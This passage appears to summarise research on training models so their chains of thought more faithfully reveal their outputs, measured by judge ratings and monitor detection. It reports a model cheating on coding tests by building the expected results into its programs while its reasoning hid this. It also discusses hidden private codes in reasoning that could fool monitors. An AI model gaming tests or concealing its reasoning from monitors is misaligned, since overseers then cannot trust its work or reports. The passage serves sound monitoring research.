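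A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which some harmless phrase comes to mean "yes". To discourage this, the method penalises the model if the same reasoning no longer leads to roughly the same outputs, so the model has to improve by choosing different words. The training also focuses on the least informative chains of thought, because the average could be good even if some were very uninformative.

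The researchers first tried this on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered an AI judge's average rating of its completeness and clarity on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, which weren't part of the training, it recovered only 24%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well in this experiment.

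Length didn't explain the results in a programming experiment. There the researchers started from a small model that often cheated, writing code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, while its reasoning gave no hint of this:

| | Before | After | After a reward for length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
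| Cheating that a monitor detects from the reasoning | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Before the training, the model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the expected test results built in. Afterwards, its reasoning more often described what the program did. Much of the improvement came from reasoning that led to honest solutions rather than from open admissions of cheating. A monitor reading the reasoning still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

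It is less certain that the training makes an answer depend more on the text. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether each added passage shifted the probability of the final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of chains with at least one passage that shifted it rose from 37.4% to 41.9% in the model trained to be brief, but the margins of error overlap widely. On Scruples, the share rose from 15% to 18%, while the reasoning became almost twice as long and such passages became rarer within it.

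On three sets of harmful requests, monitors got better at predicting from a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning whether its response would be safe. On one set, HarmBench, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The reasoning became a better guide to the response because the model was less likely to write a plan to comply and then not carry it out. The measured influence of the reasoning on the response did not increase.

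The reward is also of little use when a model gives the same output every time. A model that always answers 80 to the pen question gets no reward for even accurate reasoning, because the prompt already determines the answer. The researchers have not yet established how well the gains persist through further training, particularly as models get better at working without a CoT.
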